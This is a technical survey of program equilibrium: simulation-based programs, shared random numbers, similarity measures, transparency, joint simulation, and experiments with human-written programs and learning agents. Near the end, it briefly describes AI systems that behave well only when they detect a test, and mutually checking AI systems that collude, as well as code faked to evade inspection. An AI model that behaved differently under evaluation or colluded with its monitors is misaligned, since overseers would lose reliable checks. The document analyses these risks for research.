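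Suppose ε = 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so T = 3.

| Time step | List that the programs receive | What they respond to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04, … | Nothing; they play their opening actions |
| 2 | 0.81, 0.04, … | Step 1 |
| 3 | 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, … | Steps 1 and 2 |
| 4, the real game | 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, … | Steps 1 to 3 |

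If the programs use the same ε, they always agree on the time step. A simulated program cannot detect that its list is missing some numbers, because the rest looks like any other random list. It is like a player in a repeated game of random length, who never knows which round is the last.

In the punishment game, player 1's program can now punish whoever defected first. If player 2 defects at step 2 and player 3 retaliates at step 3, the history shows that player 2 defected first. The policy can also depend on the whole history, not just the last action.

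Programs have private random numbers as well. A program that used them could act differently in the real game than in the simulation. So whenever a simulated program reads its private numbers, the history records a special symbol instead of the program's action, and the policy can treat this symbol as a deviation. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program's output depends on its private numbers, so the test is only whether the program reads them.

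DiGiovanni and Clifton's disclosure programs also coordinate when to stop, but they rely on a shared device that detects how deeply the calls are nested. They can read one another's mixed strategies directly, whereas Cooper and colleagues' programs get only single actions.

### Halting and running time

Each call removes at least one number from the front of the list, so every simulated program starts closer to the first number below ε than its caller did. A program whose list starts with that number acts without simulating anyone. Calls therefore nest at most T deep, and the programs halt with probability 1. If the players choose different values of ε, the same argument works with the smallest of them. One player may submit a different kind of program, as long as it meets some mild conditions, such as not simulating itself directly.

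But the expected running time is infinite if ε is small. With three players and the same ε, a program makes 4ᵀ − 1 calls, counting calls within calls. That is 63 calls for T = 3 and more than a million for T = 10. With ε = 0.01, each extra time step is only 1% less likely than the one before, while the number of calls roughly quadruples.

Most of these calls are repeats. Three programs at T earlier time steps can produce only 3T different results, or 30 when T = 10. If the programs store each result and reuse it, three programs with ε = 0.01 need 297 different calls on average. The expected running time is then polynomial in 1/ε if the policies also run in polynomial time. If applying a policy to t time steps takes time proportional to tᵏ, the expected total grows no faster than (1/ε)ᵏ⁺¹.

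### The folk theorem with shared random numbers

Cooper and colleagues prove that for any payoffs that are feasible with correlation and give every player more than their minimax value, some equilibrium of these programs produces those payoffs if ε is small enough. The proof uses repeated games.

In the program game, only the last time step is real, and it is step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. In a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε, round t has the same weight in a player's average payoff. An equilibrium of the repeated game therefore gives an equilibrium of the program game.

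The players agree on a fixed sequence of actions for each time step, with the target payoffs as its weighted average. A lemma by Eric Maskin and Drew Fudenberg shows that, for small ε, they can choose the sequence so that the average from any step onwards also stays close to the target. If a player departs from the sequence, the others hold that player to the minimax value at every later step. Suppose that a deviation gains at most G at the step where it happens and loses at least d on average afterwards. The gain has weight ε and the loss has weight 1 − ε, so deviating doesn't pay if

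εG ≤ (1 − ε)d,

which is true for every small enough ε.

These payoffs include some that Tennenholtz's independently randomising programs cannot reach. In the Battle of the Sexes, both programs can play action a at odd time steps and action b at even ones. Their actions always match, and with ε = 0.01 each player has an expected payoff of very nearly 1.5.

If the environment supplies no shared list, the players can try to make one. As in Fortnow's construction, each player puts a random string into the program text and the programs combine the strings. Here they use the result to generate the list. But strings of finite length can produce only finitely many lists, so there is a last possible time step. A program that could recognise that step would know it was in the real game and could defect safely. Cooper and colleagues hope that long strings would make the step too hard to find and hardly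 worth exploiting, but they leave the question to later work.

### Three pirates with separate random numbers

Without a shared list, each program draws its own numbers and counts its own time step. The programs still halt, and storing results still keeps the expected running time polynomial in 1/ε, but they no longer detect deviations at the same time. Cooper and colleagues show why this matters with a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. Each pirate can cooperate (C), defect by running off with the gold (D), or hire a lawyer (L).

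| What the pirates do | Gold pieces |
|---|---|
| All cooperate | 10 each |
| One hires a lawyer and the others cooperate | 9 for the one who hires, 10 for each of the others |
| At least one defects and at most one hires a lawyer | 14 each for the first two defectors in numerical order (or the only one), 0 for the rest |
| Two or three hire a lawyer | 9 each |

With shared random numbers, the pirates can all cooperate in equilibrium. Each program plays C unless the history contains a deviation, in which case it plays L. A deviator gains at most 4 at the first step with a deviation and loses at least 1 at each later step, so the agreement holds if ε is at most 1/5. This works because the other two pirates always hire their lawyers together.

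With separate numbers, pirate 1 can submit a program that finds the first number below ε, defects if the next number is below 3/4, and otherwise cooperates. No simulation removes that next number from the list, so the program takes the same action at every time step of a run. When the other two programs simulate it, each gets defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what pirate 1's program does in the real game.

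Suppose they respond to defection by hiring lawyers. Both do so at most 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 then gets 9. Otherwise pirate 1 gets 14 by defecting or 10 by cooperating, which averages 13, so pirate 1 expects at least

9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75.

If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 still gets 14 whenever it defects, and gets 10 if all three happen to cooperate:

3/4 × 14 + (1/4)³ × 10 ≈ 10.66.

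Both are more than 10, and mixing the two responses does no better. Defection would deter pirate 1 from defecting only if the probability were below about 69%, and lawyers would do so only if it were above about 88%. The probability is 3/4, so neither response deters pirate 1.

### Which agreements survive

Cooper and colleagues' general condition describes the same kind of deviation. Suppose the players have agreed on strategies s₁, …, sₙ with payoffs v₁, …, vₙ. Player i switches to another strategy s′ᵢ with probability q. Each other player j notices with probability q, independently, and responds to the observed action a with a punishment Sⱼ(a). Write Sⱼ(s′ᵢ) for the average punishment when player i's actions follow s′ᵢ. An equilibrium of these programs requires, for every player i,

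vᵢ ≥ min over the punishments Sⱼ of max over q and s′ᵢ of uᵢ((1 − q)sᵢ + qs′ᵢ, (1 − q)sⱼ + qSⱼ(s′ᵢ) for all j ≠ i).

In words, the others must have punishments that make every such deviation unprofitable, although they cannot coordinate when to use them. The condition is nearly sufficient too. An equilibrium exists if every deviation costs player i at least λq, for some λ above zero. (The printed theorem has the sign of this margin reversed, but the proof uses it in this form.)

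The condition allows some two-player agreements that the earlier program could not enforce. In a variant of the earlier trust game, a charitable player 2 returns $4 of the $6 and a greedy one returns $2. The players want player 1 always to send the money and player 2 to be greedy half the time, which gives each about $3. Player 2's program can be charitable at odd time steps and greedy at even ones, and player 1's can keep the money if its latest simulation shows player 2 being greedy at an odd step. The earlier program has no time steps, so it cannot tell whether a greedy action was part of the agreement.

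Separate numbers are not a disadvantage when payoffs are additively separable, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action. A player's expected payoff then depends only on how often each player takes each action, not on whether their actions are correlated. Cooper and colleagues prove that in these games, programs without shared numbers can reach all payoffs that are feasible without correlation and give every player more than their minimax value.

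The Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs is additively separable, and so is the punishment game. If player 2 defects with probability q in the punishment game, player 2 gains 5q on average. Each of the two responses reduces player 2's payoff by 3 and occurs with probability at least q(1 − ε), so the average total loss is at least 6q(1 − ε). Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6. The pirates' payoffs are not separable, because a second lawyer matters only if there is a first.

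### The limits of simulation

Other simulation-based programs can sometimes do better. In the trust game from the two-player case, where a greedy player 2 keeps all $6, a single simulation could not deter occasional greed. But player 2 can submit a program that is always fair and simulates nobody, and player 1 can submit one that simulates player 2 twice, on independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both results are fair. If player 2 switches to being greedy with probability q, player 2 expects

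(1 − q)²(2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³,

which is never more than 2. The two simulations do not set off an endless tree of calls here, because player 2's program makes none.

Cooper and colleagues define a class of "simulationist" programs to find out how far such ideas can go. A simulationist program uses the other players' programs only by running them, and any program it supplies as an opponent in such a run must be one of the submitted programs or itself simulationist. Without this restriction on opponents, a program could give its opponent a test program that reads the opponent's text and reveals what it finds through its action. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld says that this recursive definition is partly an attempt to make precise what it means to respond to behaviour rather than text.

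Cooper and colleagues also exclude programs that punish by running forever. They then prove that no simulationist programs without shared random numbers can sustain cooperation among the pirates. A program's depth is the length of its longest chain of nested calls, which depends on its random numbers. A deviator can submit a program that works out the depth at which the original program would run and defects only if that depth is at least some number t. The other players' programs can observe the defection and respond only when their own depth is at least t + 1, because a program's calls always have smaller depth than the program itself.

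For the pirates, the argument runs as follows:

1. Let t be the largest depth that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4. Suppose pirate 1 defects whenever the depth is t or more.
2. Defecting in response cannot deter pirate 1, who would still get at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5. The others must therefore hire lawyers, and both have to do so.
3. Let p be the probability that pirate 1 defects and r the probability that pirate 2's program reaches depth t + 1. Even if pirate 3 always responds, pirate 1 gains 4p(1 − r) − r. To prevent a gain, r must be at least 4p/(4p + 1), which is at least 3/4 because p is.
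4. Now suppose that pirate 2 defects at depth t + 1 or more. By the same reasoning, pirate 1's program must reach depth t + 2 with probability at least 3/4. But t was the largest depth that it reaches that often, so this is a contradiction.

Ten gold pieces each is feasible and more than any pirate's minimax value, so by Tennenholtz's folk theorem it can be achieved in a program equilibrium. Programs that compare texts can enforce it because if one pirate changes his program's text, both of the others are certain to notice. Without shared random numbers, simulation therefore cannot reach all the equilibria that text comparison can.

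Nobody knows exactly which equilibria simulationist programs can reach. Some may need players to draw their time steps from different kinds of distribution. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which a government chooses between democracy and dictatorship, while 99 citizens choose whether to pay taxes. A citizen could evade taxes only at very late time steps, and to deter this, the government has to be more likely than the citizen to reach those steps. To deter the government from turning to dictatorship, some citizen has to be more likely than the government to reach certain earlier steps. These two requirements cannot both be met if every player stops with a fixed probability at each step, as in the programs above. Other distributions satisfy the theorem's conditions, but Cooper and colleagues have not proved that any programs achieve the agreement.

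### A simulation that all the players watch

A central device can also ensure that all players respond to the same events. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) let the players watch a joint simulation of their own game before they act. A single simulation would not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because players who had just watched one would know they were in the real game, and both would defect.

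The device is therefore recursive. The simulated players also watch a simulation, whose players watch another, and so on. At each level, there is a fixed probability, say 1%, that the device runs no further simulation, and the players at that level have to act without watching one. The players above them see what they did and then act, and this continues up to the real players, whose actions alone determine the payoffs. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round of a repeated game and the real game to the last.

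Suppose two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate until they see a defection and defect from then on. A player who has seen only cooperation is in the real game with probability 0.01, and would gain one unit there by defecting. With probability 0.99 the player is in a simulation, and defecting would lead to mutual defection in the real game, which lowers the player's payoff by one unit. On average, defecting lowers the payoff by 0.98 units.

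Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities when people cannot tell which of several identical situations they are in. Kovarik and colleagues show that most of the methods agree here, because players know how many simulations they have watched when they act, and only one level in the chain has that number below it. With a refusal rate of 1%, the probability of being n levels below the real game is 0.99ⁿ × 0.01. This is also the probability that a repeated game with the same chance of ending has exactly n rounds left.

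The device turns any game, with any number of players, into one strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. The usual folk theorem therefore applies, and it covers the same payoffs as Cooper and colleagues' theorem for shared random numbers. Cooper and colleagues describe their correlated programs as, very roughly, a decentralised version of the device. The shared list determines how deep the simulations go, and every program reconstructs the same history for itself. But each program needs the others' code, whereas players who use the device see only behaviour.

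The folk theorem also allows unfair equilibria. For example, one player might demand that whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten, it defects while the other cooperates. Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to be used only when everyone gains, because each player must choose to delegate to an agent that the device can simulate. This protects players from doing worse than without the device, but the gains can still be split unevenly.

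A fixed limit on the number of simulations is more damaging. Suppose the device runs at most three. Players who have watched three know that they are in the real game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma they defect. Players who have watched two then have nothing to gain by cooperating, and the same reasoning applies to players who have watched one or none. It could also undermine Cooper and colleagues' programs if the random strings are finite, because there is then a last time step. An uncertain limit avoids the problem if there is always some chance of another simulation. In some other games, even a known limit allows better outcomes.

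The players must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real game. Kovarik and colleagues give an example in which this is easy to arrange. Alice and Bob each want to donate up to $100,000 to a charity, but only if the other gives too. Each sends a program to Cecile, whom they both trust. The programs receive only the amounts from the nested simulations and return a number, so they cannot tell which run is real. If the programs instead had to pay from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need a convincing copy of the bank's systems. Kovarik and colleagues expect the difficulty to rise sharply as agents interact more with the outside world. They suggest that cryptography might let the players run the joint simulation themselves, without a trusted third party.

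## Programs that see only part of their opponent

The programs described so far read their opponent's whole text or run it. Companies rarely publish that much about their software, and people cannot show each other their reasoning. Players can still cooperate with much less information, as long as what each player sees changes when the other decides to defect.

### Players whose plans may leak

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass call players "translucent" if others may notice when they change their plans. For instance, someone who meant to cooperate but decides to defect may look guilty, and the other player may notice in time to defect as well. The usual argument for defecting leaves out this possibility.

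Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, apply the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player intends to cooperate and believes that the other will cooperate with probability β. The player also believes that the other would notice a switch to D with probability α, and would then defect too. With the usual payoffs, the player expects 2β from cooperating and 1 + 2(1 − α)β from defecting. Cooperating is at least as good if

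αβ ≥ 1/2.

A player who is sure that the other will cooperate needs to expect only a 50% chance that the other would notice. If β is 0.8, α must be at least 0.625.

Capraro and Halpern want to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments, where they play over computers and nothing can leak. They suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory. The published version, Capraro and Halpern (2016), adds evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies.

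The model also fits the finding that larger groups contribute more to a common pool. Suppose each of N players has a dollar, and every dollar in the pool returns 50 cents to each player. A player who keeps the dollar gains 50 cents. But each of the other N − 1 players may notice and withhold a dollar too, which costs the first player 50αβ cents on average. Contributing is therefore worthwhile if αβ(N − 1) ≥ 1, which is easier to satisfy in a larger group.

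Only the player's beliefs matter here, and they may be false. A player who understood that no information leaks in an anonymous experiment would defect. With programs, information can really leak, because a player can learn something about the program the other has submitted.

### One number for similarity

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) let each program see a single number that measures how different the two programs are. A mediator might supply this number, or the players might know that their programs came from the same code base. The simplest programs cooperate if the number they see is at most some threshold, and otherwise defect.

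Suppose that players may submit only such programs, and that the difference between two programs is the distance between their thresholds. Each program receives this difference plus its own random error, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If both players submit a threshold of 1, the true difference is 0, so the value each program receives never exceeds the threshold and both cooperate.

If player 1 lowers its program's threshold by a small amount Δ, the program cooperates less often, both because its threshold is lower and because the difference it perceives is larger. Its probability of cooperating falls by 2Δ, while that of player 2's program falls by only Δ. The table shows the results when player 2's threshold is 1. In the last column, cooperating gives the other player three units instead of two.

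| Player 1's threshold | Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Player 1's payoff | Player 1's payoff if cooperation brings 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100% | 80% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 80% | 2 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

With the usual payoffs, it is an equilibrium for both programs to have a threshold of 1, but not a strict one, because player 1 does equally well with any threshold from 0.5 to 1. If cooperation brings three units, player 1 does worse with any threshold other than 1. It is also an equilibrium for both programs to share any other threshold between 0 and 1, or for both to have thresholds at or below 0, in which case they always defect.

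The distribution of the errors matters, but their size does not. If errors range up to 10, the players can submit thresholds of 10. Normally distributed errors, however, have no upper limit, so no finite threshold guarantees cooperation, even between exact copies. With the usual payoffs, the players must then submit equal thresholds no higher than the most likely error. At best, each program cooperates half the time and each player gets 1.5.

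### What a measure of similarity can achieve

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. If the payoffs from a pair of mixed strategies are individually rational, the players use those strategies in an equilibrium under some measure of difference. A measure with two values is enough. It equals 0 if both players submit the agreed programs and 1 otherwise. The programs play the agreed strategies when the value is 0 and punish the other player when it is 1.

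One bit can therefore support every payoff in Tennenholtz's theorem, including the unequal ones. But the measure that produces this bit makes the comparison that CliqueBot would otherwise make, and someone has to design it for one particular agreement, so it has little to do with similarity.

A second theorem concerns more natural measures. It covers symmetric games with additively separable payoffs, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and sets three conditions:

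- The measure treats the two players alike.
- No program looks more similar to a given program than an exact copy does.
- A player can adopt any strategy while looking as different from the opponent as possible.

Under these conditions, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other. Roughly, a player who was getting less could do better by copying the other's program. The theorem rules out a bargain that text comparison allows, in which one player takes the whole gain. It does not determine how often the players cooperate, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

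The result can fail when payoffs are not separable. In one example, two players who have agreed to cooperate must also choose between an outcome that pays them 3 and 1 and one that pays them 1 and 3. Similarity helps them cooperate but does not determine which of them gets the 3.

### Can neural networks learn it?

To find out whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way, Oesterheld and colleagues built a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating is a complicated task. An action is a function that turns ten numbers into three. Two fixed functions represent full cooperation and full defection. A network benefits its opponent by staying close to the first and itself by staying close to the second. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. The networks have about 9,000 parameters and receive an eleventh input, which is the average distance between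 their outputs plus a small error.

The two networks took turns learning, each adjusting its parameters to do better against the other's current version. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Defecting is the best reply to an opponent that ignores similarity, so training didn't push either network to start responding to similarity.

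In 28 further runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against an exact copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. This taught it to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect when it was large. The networks then trained against each other, and 26 of the 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, slightly more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only about 0.04 on average, which is consistent with the theorem on equal payoffs.

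Much of the cooperation came from the first stage of training. The networks cooperated almost fully immediately after it, then unlearned part of this when they trained against each other. A network that has learned to tell copies from random networks may also cooperate too readily with an opponent trained to defect. The researchers also tried LOLA, a method in which each learner takes account of how its opponent learns. It sometimes produced cooperation without the first stage, but the same settings often failed from a different random starting point.

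### Paying to simulate the other player

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study a simpler arrangement than the recursive simulation in their 2024 paper. One player can give up some of its payoff to find out exactly what the other will do, while the other learns nothing.

In their main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI system made by a company called Bobble. If the system cooperates, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If Bobble has told it to defect, Bobble takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without simulation, Alice declines and neither gains anything. But suppose she can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the system in a sandbox before she decides.

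Alice will not check every time. If she did, Bobble would always cooperate, and she would be wasting her money. In the equilibrium with simulation, both randomise:

- Bobble defects with probability d. Compared with trusting blindly, checking saves Alice $100,000 × d on average, which equals the $7,000 cost if d is 7%.
- Alice checks with probability s and otherwise trusts Bobble. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating and $150,000 × (1 − s) on average by defecting. These are equal if s is 5/6.

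Bobble then expects $25,000, and Alice expects 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250. If checking cost only $1,000, Bobble would defect 1% of the time. Alice would still check five times in six, because Bobble's incentives would be the same. If checking cost more than $20,000, Alice would do better to walk away. Even when checking is cheap, there is also an equilibrium in which Bobble defects and Alice walks away without checking.

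Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation helps both players when lack of trust is the only obstacle. To test for this, imagine that the second player publicly commits to an action and the first gives the best reply. If the result is better for both than every Nash equilibrium of the base game, then cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is also better for both. (The theorem needs a further condition about ties between best replies.)

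The Prisoner's Dilemma fails this test. Kovařík and colleagues assume that a player who simulates always gives the best reply, and the best reply to C is D. A player who committed to cooperating would therefore get 0, and the simulating player would learn nothing useful. εGroundedFairBot can sustain cooperation because it responds to C with C instead of the best reply.

Simulation can also harm both players by removing the privacy on which their cooperation depends. Suppose a man and a woman could start a business that earns them 100 each, and she would then protect her share with a four-letter password. He would not risk prison by guessing among 456,976 possibilities. But if he can easily simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money. She foresees this and refuses to start the business. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulating player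 can benefit.

### When nothing visible depends on the action

Duclaux and colleagues give a general model of partial visibility. A program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's text. The belief is a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might have submitted, and a transparency map determines which belief each submitted program produces. With full transparency, the belief gives probability 1 to the true program, while with no transparency, every program produces the same belief.

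A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program π that they might submit, every belief μ that it might receive and every action x, there is another program that

- produces the same belief about itself as π does, and
- plays x when it receives μ.

If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. The proof is short:

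1. Suppose (π₁, π₂) is a program equilibrium in which the programs play a₁ and a₂. Let μ be the belief that π₁ receives, and let x be player 1's best reply to a₂ in the base game.
2. By assumption, player 1 could submit a program ρ that looks the same as π₁ to player 2's program and plays x on receiving μ.
3. Player 2's program would receive the same belief as before and still play a₂. Player 1 would therefore get u₁(x, a₂).
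4. Since (π₁, π₂) is an equilibrium, this is no more than u₁(a₁, a₂). So a₁ is also a best reply to a₂.
5. The same argument applies to player 2, so (a₁, a₂) is a Nash equilibrium of the base game.
6. Conversely, the players can reach any pure Nash equilibrium by submitting programs that ignore their input.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect even if only one of them has undetectable deviations. By steps 1 to 4, that player defects. The other can guarantee a payoff of 1 by submitting DefectBot, and so defects too.

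How much a program learns about its opponent therefore matters less than how closely that information is connected to the opponent's behaviour. A signal could reveal who wrote the opponent's program, in which language and in what year, but it would support no cooperation if every author could have written a defecting program that gave the same signal. Duclaux and colleagues also apply this argument to testing. If an AI system can tell a test from real use, it can behave well in the test and deviate undetectably elsewhere.

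### How much transparency is enough?

To study the cases between full transparency and none, Duclaux and colleagues adapted a library of eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD and four that simulate the opponent against simple programs. Each adapted program acts on a belief about which program it faces. It cooperates if the probability that the original program would cooperate with its opponent reaches a threshold called its caution. A program with a caution of 0.8, for example, must be at least 80% sure. DUPOC loses its protection against exploitation, because its belief may be misleading.

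The beliefs give most weight to programs that resemble the true opponent. One version measures resemblance by behaviour, counting the programs in the library against which two programs act differently. The other compares the structure of their source code. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal drawn from the belief removes. For instance, a signal that always narrowed the eight programs down to the right four would remove one of three bits of uncertainty, so its transparency would be 1/3.

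Duclaux and colleagues varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and tried nine levels of caution. For each combination, they computed all the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. Each program scored 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 3 and the cooperator scored −1. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

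| Caution | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on source code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation emerges abruptly as transparency rises. With a caution of 0.8 and beliefs based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it, although mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency, where they cycle and cooperate only part of the time.

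Duclaux and colleagues have in mind an application to AI systems that are supposed to check each other. Mutual cooperation between these systems is collusion, so a designer would want to keep transparency below the threshold.

The numbers should not be applied to other settings, because they depend on the convention that proofs of failed searches do not fit in the budget. If those proofs do fit, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no single threshold above which it always appears. The numbers also depend on the library. Duclaux and colleagues tried other libraries only at full transparency, and a player in the sweep can deviate only to one of the eight programs.

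Adding a program with a smaller search budget to the library, such as DUPOC(10), could undo the result. The comparison of source code ignores search budgets, so DUPOC(10) and DUPOC(10⁹) would produce the same belief at any level of transparency below full. Yet DUPOC(10) always defects, because no useful proof fits in ten symbols. A player could therefore submit DUPOC(10) and receive the same cooperation as with DUPOC(10⁹). The sweep avoids this problem because all its proof-searching programs have the same budget.

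### Is the code shown the code that runs?

Even full access to an opponent's source code helps only if the opponent actually runs that code. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the opponent might supply fake code or change the code after sharing it. A player who can do either can deviate undetected, however much of the code the other player reads. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one such player is enough to leave mutual defection as the only outcome.

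The check does not have to be perfect. Suppose both players promise to submit CliqueBot, and an inspection detects a substitute with probability q, in which case the other player defects. Secretly running DefectBot then pays

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 2q,

which is no more than the honest payoff of 2 if q is at least 1/2. This is Capraro and Halpern's condition for a player who is sure that the other will cooperate, except that here the leak is real.

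Oesterheld and colleagues consider players who try to fake a perceived difference of zero. With the usual payoffs and thresholds equal to the largest possible error, the same limit applies: mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if the fakes succeed at most half the time. (The condition printed in their appendix is always true and is presumably a misprint, but this limit follows from their set-up.)

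Alice has to detect defection more reliably when Bobble has more to gain from it. Bobble can gain six times as much from an undetected defection as from cooperating, so Alice has to catch a defection at least five times in six.

A published checksum can show that a file has not changed, but not that its owner runs it. It is safer if a third party whom both players trust runs the programs and carries out their actions, as Cecile does with the two donations to charity. If the owners carry out the actions themselves, they can ignore their programs' output.

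Honest players may also refuse an inspection because their code contains trade secrets, or because revealing too much can destroy the cooperation that the inspection was supposed to protect, as in the password example. A mediator who read both programs and reported only how similar they were would reveal much less, but the players would have to trust the mediator's report.

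## Programs written by people, learning algorithms and language models

A proof that two programs are in equilibrium does not show that anyone would write them. People, learning algorithms and language models have all played program games, and most of their programs do not look much like the ones in the theory.

### The 2013 LessWrong tournament

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a tournament on the discussion site LessWrong and published the scores in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*. Each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. The function received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. Each of the 21 programs played every other program once in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. If a program crashed or ran out of time, it was scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent was scored as if the program had defected. Mennen chose this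 rule so that nobody would gain by failing to answer.

The three highest scorers ignored the opponent's code and acted at random. But the result of a single run of such a tournament depends heavily on luck, and a reader who reran the tournament 100 times got a different ranking.

| Entry | How it played | Score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
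| rpglover64 | Chose at random, half and half | 38 | 32.0 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random, half and half | 36 | 32.5 |
| selbram | Defected in every match of the tournament | 34 | 36.2 |
| Quinn | Cooperated only with CooperateBots | 33 | 37.1 |
| Three CooperateBots | Always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.1 |

Quinn's program probably led because of a test that other entrants relied on. The sample program in Mennen's announcement cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot. Quinn's program passes this test and then defects, which earns 3 points.

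Quinn also waited nine seconds before defecting. An opponent that simulated it twice ran out of time and got 0, while Quinn got 1. Mutual defection would have given Quinn the same 1, so the delay only lowered rivals' scores. That makes sense in a contest for first place, but not in a program game, where players care only about their own payoffs.

Random programs could fool an opponent that simulated them by cooperating in the simulation and defecting in the match. But against a program that copies one simulated action, Sy's program would average 1 − 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.2, while CooperateBot would get 2. Random play did well because enough of the other entries cooperated under less demanding conditions.

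Some programs didn't do what their authors intended. One crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that itself ran code. Another cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, which its author had noticed before submitting it. selbram wrote a program that copied its opponent's simulated action, provided the opponent could properly reproduce its own text. selbram expected to meet many similar programs, but selbram's program never cooperated with any opponent.

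Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, takes the random winners as evidence that analysing code had failed. The reruns suggest that the winners were partly lucky, but they give little support to code reading, since the two programs with the highest averages defected against nearly everyone. The average payoff in the reruns was about 1.5 per match, halfway between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. According to Glass, a successor tournament in 2014 used a programming language with safe simulation of the opponent built in.

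### Learning against a transparent opponent

The entrants of 2013 had one attempt each. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, studied players that adjust their policies a little after every game, 1,000 times in all. Four probabilities describe a policy:

- the probability of simulating the opponent instead of acting at once, which is at most 0.999;
- the probability of cooperating when acting at once;
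- the probability of cooperating after simulating a C;
- the probability of cooperating after simulating a D.

εGroundedFairBot with ε = 0.001 is the policy (0.999, 1, 1, 0), so the learners could in principle find it. Hutter calculates the result of the nested simulations with a formula and does not run them.

The experiments compare three learning rules. Let a and b be the two players' settings and V₁(a, b) player 1's expected payoff. A naive learner changes a in the direction that raises V₁(a, b) fastest, as if b were fixed. A learner that uses LOLA expects player 2 to learn as well, so it tries to raise

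V₁(a, b + η∇V₂(a, b)),

where ∇V₂ is the direction in which player 2 would change b, and η is how far ahead player 1 looks. Because this direction depends on a, player 1 can choose a partly for its effect on what player 2 learns. The third rule, SOS, limits that effect to make learning more stable.

Hutter tried the rules on a Prisoner's Dilemma and on Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve (cooperate) or go straight (defect). In both games, a player gets 30 if both cooperate, 40 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. If both defect, each gets 10 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and −30 in Chicken. The table shows the average final payoff when both players use the same rule.

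| Learning rule | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10 | 20 |
| LOLA, η = 1 | 28.8 | 22.5 |
| LOLA, η = 3 | 29.8 | 21.2 |
| LOLA, η = 30 | 23.9 | 19.7 |
| SOS, η = 1 | 27.0 | 21.4 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, naive learners end up in mutual defection, as did most of the networks that saw only a similarity score and had no special training. Even when Hutter started some naive learners close to εGroundedFairBot, so that they cooperated at first, cooperation began to decay after a few hundred steps. Against an opponent that nearly always copies but sometimes acts at random, cooperating unconditionally scores slightly higher than copying, because it doesn't answer stray defections with more defections. Naive learners therefore drift towards unconditional cooperation, which removes the other player's reason to cooperate. LOLA learners take this effect into account, and their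 cooperation lasted for all 1,000 steps.

LOLA learners that start from random points reach policies close to εGroundedFairBot. One learner usually defects fairly often in the rare cases when it acts without simulating. The other cooperates after some simulated defections and gets a slightly lower payoff.

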